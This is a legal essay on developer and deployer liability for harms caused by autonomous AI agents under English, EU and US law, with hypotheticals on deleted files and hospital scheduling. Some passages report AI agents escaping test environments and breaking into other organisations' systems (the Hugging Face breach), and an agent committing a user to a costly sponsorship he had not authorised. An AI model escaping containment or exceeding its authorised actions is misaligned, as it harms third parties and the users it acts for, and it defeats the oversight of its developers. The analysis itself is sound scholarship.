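The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places this passage in the discussion of causation, where the issue is whether the AI's act breaks the link between a company's carelessness and the harm. The claimant would still have to prove that the company had been careless, although the passage sounds like strict liability with an exception when read out of context. SCL's *UKJT says English law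 already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) confirms that the taskforce generally rejects liability without fault.

The taskforce compares an AI developer with a knife manufacturer, which knows that criminals may misuse its knives but is not usually liable when one does, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the causal link between the manufacturer and the harm. A developer might expect an agent's decision to have the same effect, since it resembles a human one. If it did, the agent's victim might have nobody to sue, whereas a stabbing victim can sue the attacker.

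The effect of autonomy on a defendant's liability is less settled than the phrase "highly likely" suggests. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reads the statement to mean that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce concedes courts may struggle to hold providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. Both views have some basis, because an agent that works alone for a week needs more careful supervision than a chatbot, but its individual actions are also harder to predict. The words "acts of the kind" reduce that difficulty, because a claimant need only show that the developer could have foreseen an agent erasing files that someone needed, not that this agent would misread this date.

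### Who owes a duty to test

The taskforce expects a developer's duty of care to depend on how specialised its product is. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes the taskforce's example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. The tool's developer may owe the patient a duty if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make errors, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that the errors would cause harm. Because "should have known" covers constructive knowledge, the developer could not protect itself by declining to measure the error rate.

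The taskforce cites a Canadian case, *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995), in which a breast implant maker was liable for not warning doctors about ruptures it had learned of from earlier reports. Those reports were field data, like Tesla's data on inattentive drivers.

Companies that build general-purpose models, known as foundation models, are in a stronger position, because the taskforce thinks they are unlikely in most circumstances to be liable for "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses". The more sensible reading of this phrase is that a company that puts a general model to a particular use should test it for that use, although the phrase could also suggest that a developer benefits from testing too little. If the archive agent runs on another company's model, the agent's developer should check how it reads dates. But the model's developer would have a weaker excuse if it had advertised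 the model for managing archives, because it would then be hard to call that use unforeseeable.

Professionals also have to test what they use. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, a member of the expert group that advised the drafters, says a professional could be negligent by failing to test or validate an AI's output effectively. An English accounting firm that relied on the agent without any checks could therefore face a claim even if the developer had tested it well.

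Missing records could hurt a defendant in England too. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce suggests that courts could draw inferences against a company, or treat the claimant's evidence more generously, when the company's failure to keep information has made the cause of the harm uncertain. The taskforce also expects experts to run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. The engineer's replay of the archive job with a full disk is such a simulation, and could help prove what caused the loss.

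Foreseeability matters less in two situations. A hospital trust has a duty to its patients that it cannot delegate, so it could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even after taking every reasonable step. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but the taskforce thinks the Act generally covers AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. That could change, because the Law Commission's *Product liability* announces a consultation that includes digital products and is open until 14 January 2027.

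### Whose knowledge counts, and when

Neither the statute nor the English statement settles whose knowledge a court should examine when software acts without anyone watching. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced that question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set prices automatically. B2C2's programmer had set the software to offer ether, another cryptocurrency, at ten bitcoin each whenever it lacked enough market data. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine removed many of the orders from its market, and the exchange's software bought ether from B2C2 for other customers at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

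Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. Nobody at B2C2 was watching when the software made the trades, so the majority examined what the programmer had known from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. He had chosen the price as a fallback and not to exploit anyone's mistake, so B2C2 won its contract claim. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

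*Quoine* is a limited guide to AI agents. It is a contract case, so the court was not deciding whether anyone had taken reasonable care. The software was also deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and the programmer had typed in the price himself. Nobody at the archive agent's developer wrote an instruction to misread a date. A court that asked only what the agent's programmers had in mind would find they knew almost nothing about its mistakes. Developers learn how a trained model behaves mostly by testing it and watching it in use, so what testers and support staff know matters at least as much as what the programmers know.

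The date of that knowledge matters too. *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two men who were paralysed from the waist down after minor operations in an English hospital in 1947. The hospital had kept glass ampoules of their spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and the court accepted that phenol had seeped in through invisible cracks. Specialists did not generally know of this danger until a textbook described it in 1951, so the Court of Appeal found no negligence. Lord Justice Denning warned, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles".

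The cracks would have been easy to test for. Denning observed that if the anaesthetists had known of the risk, they could have dyed the phenol deep blue, so that any leak would show. A developer that had no reason to think of a test can therefore argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, even if the test would have been easy to run. This argument doesn't cover a full disk, because that danger is already known.

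Denning also said that a hospital that carried on in the same way after the warning could expect a court to find it negligent. The textbook came four years after the operations, but AI developers now publish reports of new failures within weeks. A failure that nobody could have foreseen when one company released its agent may therefore be well known by the time a competitor releases a similar one. If the first company is still selling its agent by then, a court would judge it for any later harm by what it could have learned from the reports.

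## EU law: the state of knowledge and the duty to test

In a negligence case, a developer can defend itself by arguing that a reasonable company would not have found the fault. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, it will usually have to prove that nobody could have found the fault, even with the best knowledge available. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), as it is formally known, covers products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. A separate law, the AI Act, requires some developers to test their systems and keep the results.

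### When software is defective

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or over the internet. Its developer counts as the manufacturer and is liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable in the same way, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. An accounting firm that only uses the agent is not a manufacturer, but it could become one if it substantially modified the agent without the developer's involvement and then supplied it to others.

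Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, or the loss of data that isn't used for work. Lost money, breaches of privacy and discrimination aren't grounds for a claim by themselves. The client's tax records would probably fall outside the directive, because the accounting firm used them professionally. If the developer sold a home version of the agent and it erased a family's photographs, the family could recover the cost of restoring them, and could claim for distress only where national law allows. A family with a free backup would normally have no financial loss to claim.

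A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, how other products may affect it, and whether it can keep learning after sale. Expected use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. George McGee's reliance on Autopilot while he looked for his phone would fit that description.

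Under the directive, the use has to be foreseeable, not the harm. A family that lets the agent tidy a nearly full disk is using it in a foreseeable way, even if nobody at the developer imagined what the agent would do. In one of the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the European Parliament and Council add that a company is still liable for the harm if it designed its product to be capable of acting in ways nobody expected. That goes further than California's statute, which bars the autonomy defence but lets a company argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

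Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe either. A developer that publishes a system card admitting that its agent sometimes deletes protected files could still be liable when the agent does so.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although most of the evidence may be in the developer's logs. Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Judges can also require the developer to present the evidence clearly, so the developer may not be able to hand over ten million lines of logs and leave the claimant to find the relevant entry.

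The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

If a case is so technical that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. One example in the recitals is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

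The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, and testing is an obvious way to do so. It could repeat the family's job several hundred times with the same version of the agent, the same instructions and a copy of the same files. If the conditions matched and nothing went missing, that would be fair evidence that something else erased the photographs.

Disclosure covers only the evidence a defendant has. A developer that never tested its system with a full disk has no result to disclose, and the directive does not presume a defect just because a test is missing. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) found that countries differ on how much work a court can demand. Denmark's draft law lets judges order new documents compiled from existing information, while Finland's lets them change only how a party presents its existing evidence. Neither power includes ordering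 a developer to run a missing test.

### The development-risk defence

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer of a defective product can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence was already in the 1985 directive, and the European Court of Justice explained it in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997).

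Britain had adopted its own wording, which asked whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission objected that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a producer could escape liability by showing that it had taken its industry's usual precautions. The court dismissed the Commission's case because British judges had to apply the Act in line with the directive, and the Commission had not shown that they would do otherwise.

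The Commission lost, but the court interpreted the defence strictly. The test is the most advanced knowledge at the time, not industry practice. What the producer actually knew is irrelevant, because the law presumes that it was informed. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible. The new directive takes the same approach.

The court left the meaning of "accessible" to later cases. Its adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, had contrasted a study in an international English-language journal with one that a researcher in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal. That distinction was sensible in 1997, but it would be awkward for an AI company to rely on now because the company's own product could probably translate the Chinese paper in a minute.

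Under the old directive, courts looked at what was known when the product went on sale. Under the new one, they can also consider what was known while the manufacturer controlled the product, which includes any time when it could still supply updates. The hospital in *Roe* had no control over an anaesthetic it had already injected. The developer of an agent that updates online should expect a court to count discoveries made after release, because the recital on the defence mentions only the period of control. The developer might still argue that only the release date counts, because the directive joins the two periods with "or".

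Developers may also find it hard to use the defence for a failure that they know happens occasionally. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions sued under the British version of the rules. Doctors knew that some blood was infected, but at first had no test to identify the infected bags. The English High Court held that the defence protects producers only from unknown risks, so it did not cover a known risk that nobody could detect in a particular bag. Legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II* says both sides accepted that liability was strict but not absolute.

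EU courts don't have to follow that decision, but its reasoning would apply easily to AI agents. If developers know that agents sometimes delete the wrong files, being unable to predict which job will go wrong would not be a defence. The defence would apply only if nobody had recognised that kind of fault.

### A clean record and a published method

Suppose the developer releases the home version of its agent in February 2027. During long jobs the agent condenses its instructions to save memory, and after doing so many times it can lose a rule such as "never delete the family folder". The developer has run 500 trials without a deletion, but they were all too short for the agent to condense its instructions more than once.

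In October 2026 a university group published a free paper with a quick check for this problem. The tester makes the agent condense its instructions 20 times in a row and then gives it a reason to delete something. The developer never read the paper. In April 2027 the agent erases a family's photographs, and a recovery firm charges €3,000 to restore them. The family's expert runs the published check 50 times on the version the family used, and the agent deletes protected files in six of those runs.

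At that failure rate of 12 per cent, the chance that 50 runs would have exposed the problem before release is

1 − 0.88⁵⁰ ≈ 99.8 per cent.

Under the own-results standard, the developer could not have foreseen the loss. Under the reasonable-testing standard, the parties could dispute whether a small company should have found and used a four-month-old paper. That dispute is irrelevant under the development-risk defence, because the method was public and would have revealed the defect.

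The cost of testing doesn't excuse the developer either. In the earlier example of the misread dates, the Hand formula excused a start-up that stopped at 500 runs instead of paying $30,000 for 15,000. The development-risk defence would probably not excuse it, because anyone who paid for the 15,000 runs would probably have found the fault.

The result for the home version could change if the paper had appeared later, or not at all.

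| Who knew of the method before the loss | Would the defence succeed? |
|---|---|
| Anyone who read the free paper from October 2026 | No |
| Readers of a paper from March 2027, when the developer could still update the agent | Probably not |
| Only a competitor, which kept it secret | Possibly, because the developer had no access to it |
| Nobody, and no existing method would have exposed the fault | Yes, where national law allows the defence |

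Even in the last row, 500 clean runs would not be enough to establish the defence. The developer has to prove that no one knew enough to discover the fault, so it would need experts who had searched the research literature and could explain why no existing method would have worked. Its own bad test results alone would defeat the defence, because they would prove that someone could discover the fault.

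### Which countries allow the defence

EU countries have to write the directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 other countries had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and five had made no known public progress. It also noted that an official correction had changed the directive's coverage from products released after 9 December to those released after 8 December.

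Germany has since adopted its law and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria had finished consulting on a draft, but no government bill had reached its parliament by 4 December. If a country is late, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a claimant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

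Most countries with laws or drafts are keeping the development-risk defence. Covington lists Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Reed Smith adds that Germany excludes genetically engineered products from the defence and that Hungary limits it for medicines. Finland does not allow the defence, so a claimant there could win even if no scientist could have found the fault.

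Countries can also remove the defence for a specific category of products if they show that this serves the public interest and notify the Commission. A government could try to do this for AI agents, although neither law firm reports that any government has.

### What the AI Act requires developers to test

The AI Act regulates safety and gives injured people no compensation. Its strictest testing rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that rank emergency calls, screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 9, a developer must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of such a system, reduce them, and keep reviewing them with information from real use.

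The developer also has to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Suppose a developer intends a system to suggest an order for emergency calls, with a dispatcher checking each suggestion. On a busy night, a dispatcher may accept the suggested order without checking it. Another AI system may also transcribe "chest pain" wrongly before the ranking begins. The developer has to consider both possibilities, even if its manual forbids dispatchers from accepting suggestions unchecked.

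Article 9 also requires testing before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer sets in advance. For the emergency system, the threshold might be ranking no more than one life-threatening call in 1,000 as non-urgent. To show that the system meets this threshold, the developer would need about 3,000 life-threatening test calls without such an error, by the rule of three.

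Setting the threshold before testing stops a developer from choosing one to fit its results. But the developer still chooses the threshold, which only has to suit the system's purpose. A lenient threshold can make a poor system look acceptable. The Act also leaves it arguable how much risk reduction is enough. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting controls such as human oversight and technical robustness to the risks of each situation.

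Different rules apply to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belong to this category. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* describes how these duties should produce evidence that regulators and the companies building on a model can check.

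The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to investigate and fine developers a year later, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as ranking emergency calls, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

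For almost a year, therefore, the developer of a new emergency system will face strict liability for defects before Article 9 applies. Waiting for the deadline would be unwise, because an injured patient can sue in the meantime.

### Does the research exemption cover a test that escapes?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The exemption became controversial after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, as in the Hugging Face breach.

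The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has sent both companies requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first round of such requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute, citing Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that an agent had gone into service by escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

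The Commission went further in a statement to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, saying that the duties for advanced models apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. If so, a developer has duties long before anything escapes, and the official was describing when the Commission would choose to act rather than when the duties begin.

Scannell's reading is better for a model that its developer has never released. An escape also does not clearly count as "testing in real-world conditions", because the Act uses that phrase for trials that deliberately gather data outside the laboratory. The Commission's case is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use when it was involved in the Hugging Face breach. The exemption covers only work before release, so it should not protect tests of a model already on the EU market.

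Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that specialists have not agreed on how far the AI Office can act against a model its developer is still testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. The first formal cases may settle some of these questions. The AI Office could open them in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

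The Product Liability Directive has a similar gap. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. This exemption would probably protect a developer whose unreleased model escaped and injured someone. Gori points to a different exemption, for products that leave the manufacturer's control against its will, and asks whether it should be enough for a developer to say it didn't want the model to escape. That exemption fits an escaped agent poorly, because the directive's recital describes another person removing the product, and an agent is not a person.

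The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, but some members of the European Parliament want to revive the idea, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### From the regulator's file to the courtroom

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation, including test logs and signed, dated test reports, for ten years after release. Most claimants under the Product Liability Directive also have ten years from a product's release to sue. A court can order the developer to disclose its documents, so an injured person doesn't need to get them from the regulator.

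Suppose in 2028 the emergency system ranks a heart attack as non-urgent and the patient suffers lasting injury. If the test report shows that the system missed its own threshold and the developer sold it anyway, the patient has strong evidence of a defect. If the report shows that the system handled 3,000 life-threatening calls without an error, the developer can use it to rebut a presumption. But it won't help the developer much if the patient spoke with an accent that none of the test callers had.

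If the developer ran no tests, it has no results to disclose, but the AI Act helps to fill that gap. The patient could argue that by not testing, the developer broke a mandatory safety rule, so the court must presume a defect. The developer would reply that the directive's presumption covers only rules about the product, not rules about how a company develops it. The patient probably has the better argument, since Article 9 is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and aims partly to protect health. The argument is weaker for the model evaluations in Article 55, which address large-scale risks more than the safety of a particular product.

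Incident reports can also become evidence. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But if a developer reported in March that its agent had erased protected files, the report would still show that the developer knew of the problem by then. If the developer left the fault in place and another customer lost files in June, it could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the fault.

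Courts can protect trade secrets by redacting documents or restricting access to hearings, but a test report isn't automatically exempt from disclosure because it contains them. Reed Smith advises companies to find out where they keep their testing records and how quickly they could explain them. It also warns that many EU countries do not treat messages to and from in-house lawyers as privileged. In those countries, an engineer's worried email to the company's legal department could reach the claimant along with the test report.

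But the two laws don't cover the same harms. If a high-risk system unfairly rejects a job applicant, the applicant can't use the developer's test records to claim under the Product Liability Directive, because the directive doesn't cover discrimination or lost earnings on their own. The applicant would have to sue under discrimination law or another national rule, which would determine what evidence they could get.

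## Judging by the kind of harm instead of how it came about

The EU's new directive lets an injured person win without showing that the developer could have foreseen the harm. In a US negligence case, the claim can still fail because the harm was not foreseeable, and the result often depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. Abungu proposes that judges describe it very broadly when an autonomous agent injures someone.

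Abungu imagines a hospital that uses an agent to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical cardiac patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the mistake arose from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer could have anticipated. Under Abungu's proposal, the developer could not use that argument to keep the case from reaching a jury.

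### A broad duty of care

The proposal covers personal injury claims against the developers of highly autonomous agents, meaning those at level 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. Abungu borrows the scale from the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues. At level 3, a person sets the goal and the agent decides how and when to carry out the steps. At level 4, the agent can also write and run its own code without human prompting.

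It also excludes purely economic losses, because tort law has long protected people's bodies more than their money. Neither the client who lost seven years of tax records nor Hugging Face could use it.

Abungu would keep existing law where it already helps plaintiffs, replace detailed inquiries into duty with broad categories, and leave juries to examine the facts when they decide breach and proximate cause. The effect would vary by state.

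| How courts decide duty now | Example | What Abungu would change |
|---|---|---|
| They presume that the harm was foreseeable | Oregon | Nothing |
| They presume a duty, but policy reasons can defeat it | Iowa, Nebraska | Judges would accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security |
| They examine the particular facts | New York | Judges would treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable |

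Under current New York law, the dead patient's family might have to show that this particular scheduling error was foreseeable just to get a trial. Under the proposal, they would only need to show that the agent malfunctioned and someone died. In Iowa, the developer could now argue that the benefits of AI in hospitals outweigh the risks of imposing an open-ended duty. Abungu would reject that argument as too ordinary.

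Abungu concentrates on duty, rather than the later stages of a case, because a judge decides whether a duty exists and can end the case before a jury hears any evidence about the developer's conduct. Kentucky's courts moved to a more categorical approach largely because judges had been dismissing too many claims in this way.

### Did developers choose unpredictability?

Abungu's moral argument is that agents are unpredictable because of what developers call abstraction. An engineer who abstracts a component describes only its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, plans for water and beans to go in and coffee to come out, but doesn't consider where the beans were grown.

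AI developers make similar choices. They could use decision trees or written rules, which people can inspect, but they prefer large neural networks because these are more accurate and can do more. In reinforcement learning, they specify what earns a reward and let the model find its own way to earn it. Abungu concludes that a developer should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability it engineered.

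This argument works well for the hospital. A programmer could write a rule requiring a doctor's approval to move a critical patient below a routine one, and the rest of the scheduling software could be conventional too. A developer that used an unpredictable agent for this task would have had a real alternative.

The argument is much weaker for an agent that has to handle almost any office task. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, recounts how earlier researchers tried to write all the knowledge an AI system needed into its code, and failed because situations kept arising that nobody had written down. Abungu answers that less narrowly technical design choices could make AI much more predictable, but doesn't name an equally capable design that achieves this. Abungu also calls the risks of abstraction "inseparable from the benefits". If so, a developer could have avoided the risks only by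 not building that kind of system.

Rane also overstates the case for inevitability by calling random variation in a model's output inescapable. Engineers can make a language model repeat its answers exactly, though this usually makes it slower. But repeatability would not solve the problem, because a model that always handles one patient's file the same way may still do something unexpected with the next.

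Developers have more control over autonomy than over opacity. Even if nobody can explain how a model ranks patients, its developer can prevent it from changing the list without a nurse's approval. Abungu's duty could rest on that narrower point. Drivers owe pedestrians a duty of care even though any useful car can hit someone. It is enough that a developer released an agent knowing that it could not fully predict the agent's behavior.

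Rane gives a better reason to attribute that knowledge to developers. The "foreseeability paradox" is that ordinary people cannot anticipate harmful AI behaviour, while the companies that could discover it through testing have little incentive to look. People expect a system that writes like a sensible person to act like one, but developers know that it may not. Rane therefore wants courts to treat AI behaviour as "foreseeably unforeseeable" and to require developers to investigate it.

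### Herbosch and Weil

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that agents require such a large change. Medical malpractice cases, for instance, already involve uncertain causes, because a patient might have got worse under any treatment. Herbosch finds the claim that unpredictability undermines negligence law "less convincing" for current systems and recommends targeted refinements, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. A US manufacturer can be liable for such a defect even if it was careful.

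Herbosch does support some changes to the status quo. The article's economic analysis supports strict liability for developers when victims cannot protect themselves, such as patients whose hospital uses AI without telling them. Deployers would face a more flexible standard that becomes stricter as they learn more about the agent. Herbosch would also consider insurance schemes or public subsidies for systems that mostly benefit other people, such as future patients. These changes could affect the outcome of a case more than Abungu's broader duty would.

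The legal scholar Gabriel Weil also wants courts to take a broad view of foreseeability, but at the proximate cause stage. As Abungu summarises the proposal, a developer would be liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Abungu agrees with the general approach but thinks juries already treat both sides fairly at that stage.

That confidence is hard to reconcile with Abungu's own account of the law, in which a claim can fail on proximate cause because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. The hospital agent's developer could lose its argument about duty and then make the same argument to the jury. The family would get a trial but not necessarily a better chance of winning it. The two proposals work better together than alone, because Weil's change would help the family at trial and could also help a family in Oregon,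 where Abungu's proposal changes nothing.

### If every injury is foreseeable

Any agent may malfunction and hurt someone. If a developer needs to foresee only that, every injury an agent causes is foreseeable, and foreseeability no longer separates careful developers from careless ones.

Abungu replies that a duty of care does not amount to liability. The developer can still show that it took reasonable care in designing, testing and deploying the agent, or that the specific harm was not a foreseeable result of its conduct. This is a good answer, because a court doesn't have to decide who was careless at the duty stage. Every driver can foresee a crash, but a driver who crashes is not automatically negligent. Under the broader duty, though, a careful developer that could once have ended a weak claim early may now have to hand over its records and pay for a trial.

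The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise a related objection to removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that nobody takes extra precautions against a harm they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that developers could still take general precautions, such as choosing more transparent models. Requiring a nurse's approval is another general precaution, since the nurse can stop a dangerous change to the list whatever caused the agent to propose it.

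Courts would therefore separate careful from careless developers mainly when deciding breach, where test results matter again. Suppose two companies sell scheduling agents. One tests its agent on 3,000 simulated operating lists that each include an urgent heart patient. The agent wrongly moves the patient down in 12 of them, or 0.4 per cent, so the company requires a nurse to approve such moves. The other company tests only how fully its agent uses the operating rooms. Both owe patients a duty of care, and both could foresee that a scheduling error might kill someone, but only the first tested for that error and added a safeguard against it.

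Suppose the second company had also run the 3,000 lists and found no errors. It would still struggle to justify leaving out the nurse, because clean tests can rarely show that a cheap safeguard against a death is unnecessary. The tests would be a better defense against a claim that the company should have taken an expensive precaution.

The harm also has to be described more narrowly after the duty stage. Suppose the second company's agent books a patient into an operating room that is being repainted, and the fumes cause an asthma attack. This is a malfunction that injured someone, so it falls within Abungu's category. But the company was careless in not testing how its agent ranked urgent patients, which had nothing to do with paint fumes. If the category that establishes duty also settled proximate cause, the company would be liable for a risk unrelated to its mistake.

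At that stage, a better description of the harm would be that urgent patients might wait too long for treatment. That is the risk that made the company's conduct careless, and it covers the heart patient's death whatever led the agent to change the list. In the same way, the danger of a petrol explosion in *United Novelty* covered an explosion set off by a burning rat. The standard is most useful when the court chooses a kind of harm that a particular precaution could have prevented.

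### What would show reasonable care

For Herbosch, the main evidence of a developer's care is how well the agent performs its intended task. The type of mistake also matters. If the hospital agent treats a routine patient as urgent, other patients may wait longer, but if it treats an urgent patient as routine, that patient may die. Herbosch also argues that a doctor could be negligent for relying on an AI system that outperforms most doctors, if the system is outdated and worse than others that are reasonably available.

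Rane would put more of the burden on the company. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people and that nobody should use it for decisions that could seriously harm someone. A company could rebut these presumptions by publishing detailed results, letting independent testers try the system on a representative sample of real uses, and giving trusted outsiders the data and code to check the findings. A new use would require a new review. Courts would also ask who supplied the test data and whether anyone had removed embarrassing results.

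These are good questions for a judge to ask, but Rane describes current practice inaccurately. The main AI companies' system cards contain many tests of how their systems could go wrong, yet Rane writes that these companies publish none. Rane also uses Uber's crash in Tempe to illustrate how hard it is to discover what an AI system has learned, but much of that failure came from rules the engineers had written. A court should examine the design documents before it accepts that a failure was mysterious.

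Another source of evidence is the agent's own predictions. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that a developer should be treated as having constructive knowledge of a risk that its system could predict. They would use the system's goals as evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care. Courts already use manufacturers' internal risk studies similarly, including Ford's memos about the Pinto's fuel system. Mukherjee and Chang would add the warnings and confidence scores that AI systems log. A developer that ignores its system's warnings already has the information it needs, unlike the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*, who had no working radios.

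Such warnings could change the result of the Hand formula for the archive agent. Its developer expects six losses of records in 100,000 jobs a year, costing customers $2.4 million. At $40 a job, having clerks check every job would cost $4 million, more than the expected losses. But suppose the agent logs a low confidence score on 2,000 jobs, including the six that go wrong. Checking only those jobs would cost $80,000. If the checks would catch the errors, the developer should arrange them.

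Even then, only about one warning in 333 would precede a loss. The score would therefore do little to show that anyone expected the job to fail, though it would be good evidence that someone should have looked at it.

Mukherjee and Chang also argue that a developer that trains a model on material describing a risk cannot later claim ignorance of it, which goes too far. A model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every known danger, so this would make nearly everything foreseeable again. The developer may never have read the material, and the model may not connect it with its task. A warning about a particular job, or a test that reproduces the failure, is much better evidence of foresight. Mukherjee and Chang also regard failure to red-team rigorously as strong evidence of breach, which is close to the reasonable-testing standard.

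### Dividing responsibility

Describing a harm broadly doesn't settle who should pay for it when several people could have foreseen it. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that general foreseeability can help establish a duty, but argues that it cannot divide fault between a developer and a user.

Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't afford it, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Both Heyneman and the developer could have foreseen that an agent might spend too much. Yao would use the log of the interaction to find where the agent exceeded what Heyneman had authorised.

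The same approach could help in the hospital case. If the log shows that the agent asked for approval and a manager told it to ignore clinical urgency, much of the fault lies with the hospital. If the agent moved the patient without telling anyone, the court should look more closely at why the developer allowed that. Yao would make keeping this log part of the developer's duty of care.

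## Whether using test results in court discourages testing

If courts judge companies by their own test results, a company can protect itself by not testing. Similarly, a log that shows where an agent exceeded its instructions can help an injured person win a case, which gives the developer a reason not to keep one.

### Ramakrishnan's argument

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits can discourage AI developers from investigating the risks of their systems and disclosing what they find. He defends negligence as the best basis for AI liability, but calls after-the-fact liability, on its own, "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

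Companies with risky products already have commercial reasons not to look for faults, since bad results can damage their reputation. Lawsuits add another reason, because a test report can help a plaintiff prove that the product caused an injury and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Carmakers and chemical companies face the same temptation, but regulators push them to test. Ramakrishnan writes that AI developers have no comparable regulator. He finds this especially worrying because most of the expertise is inside the companies, so society relies on them to find the dangers of their own systems.

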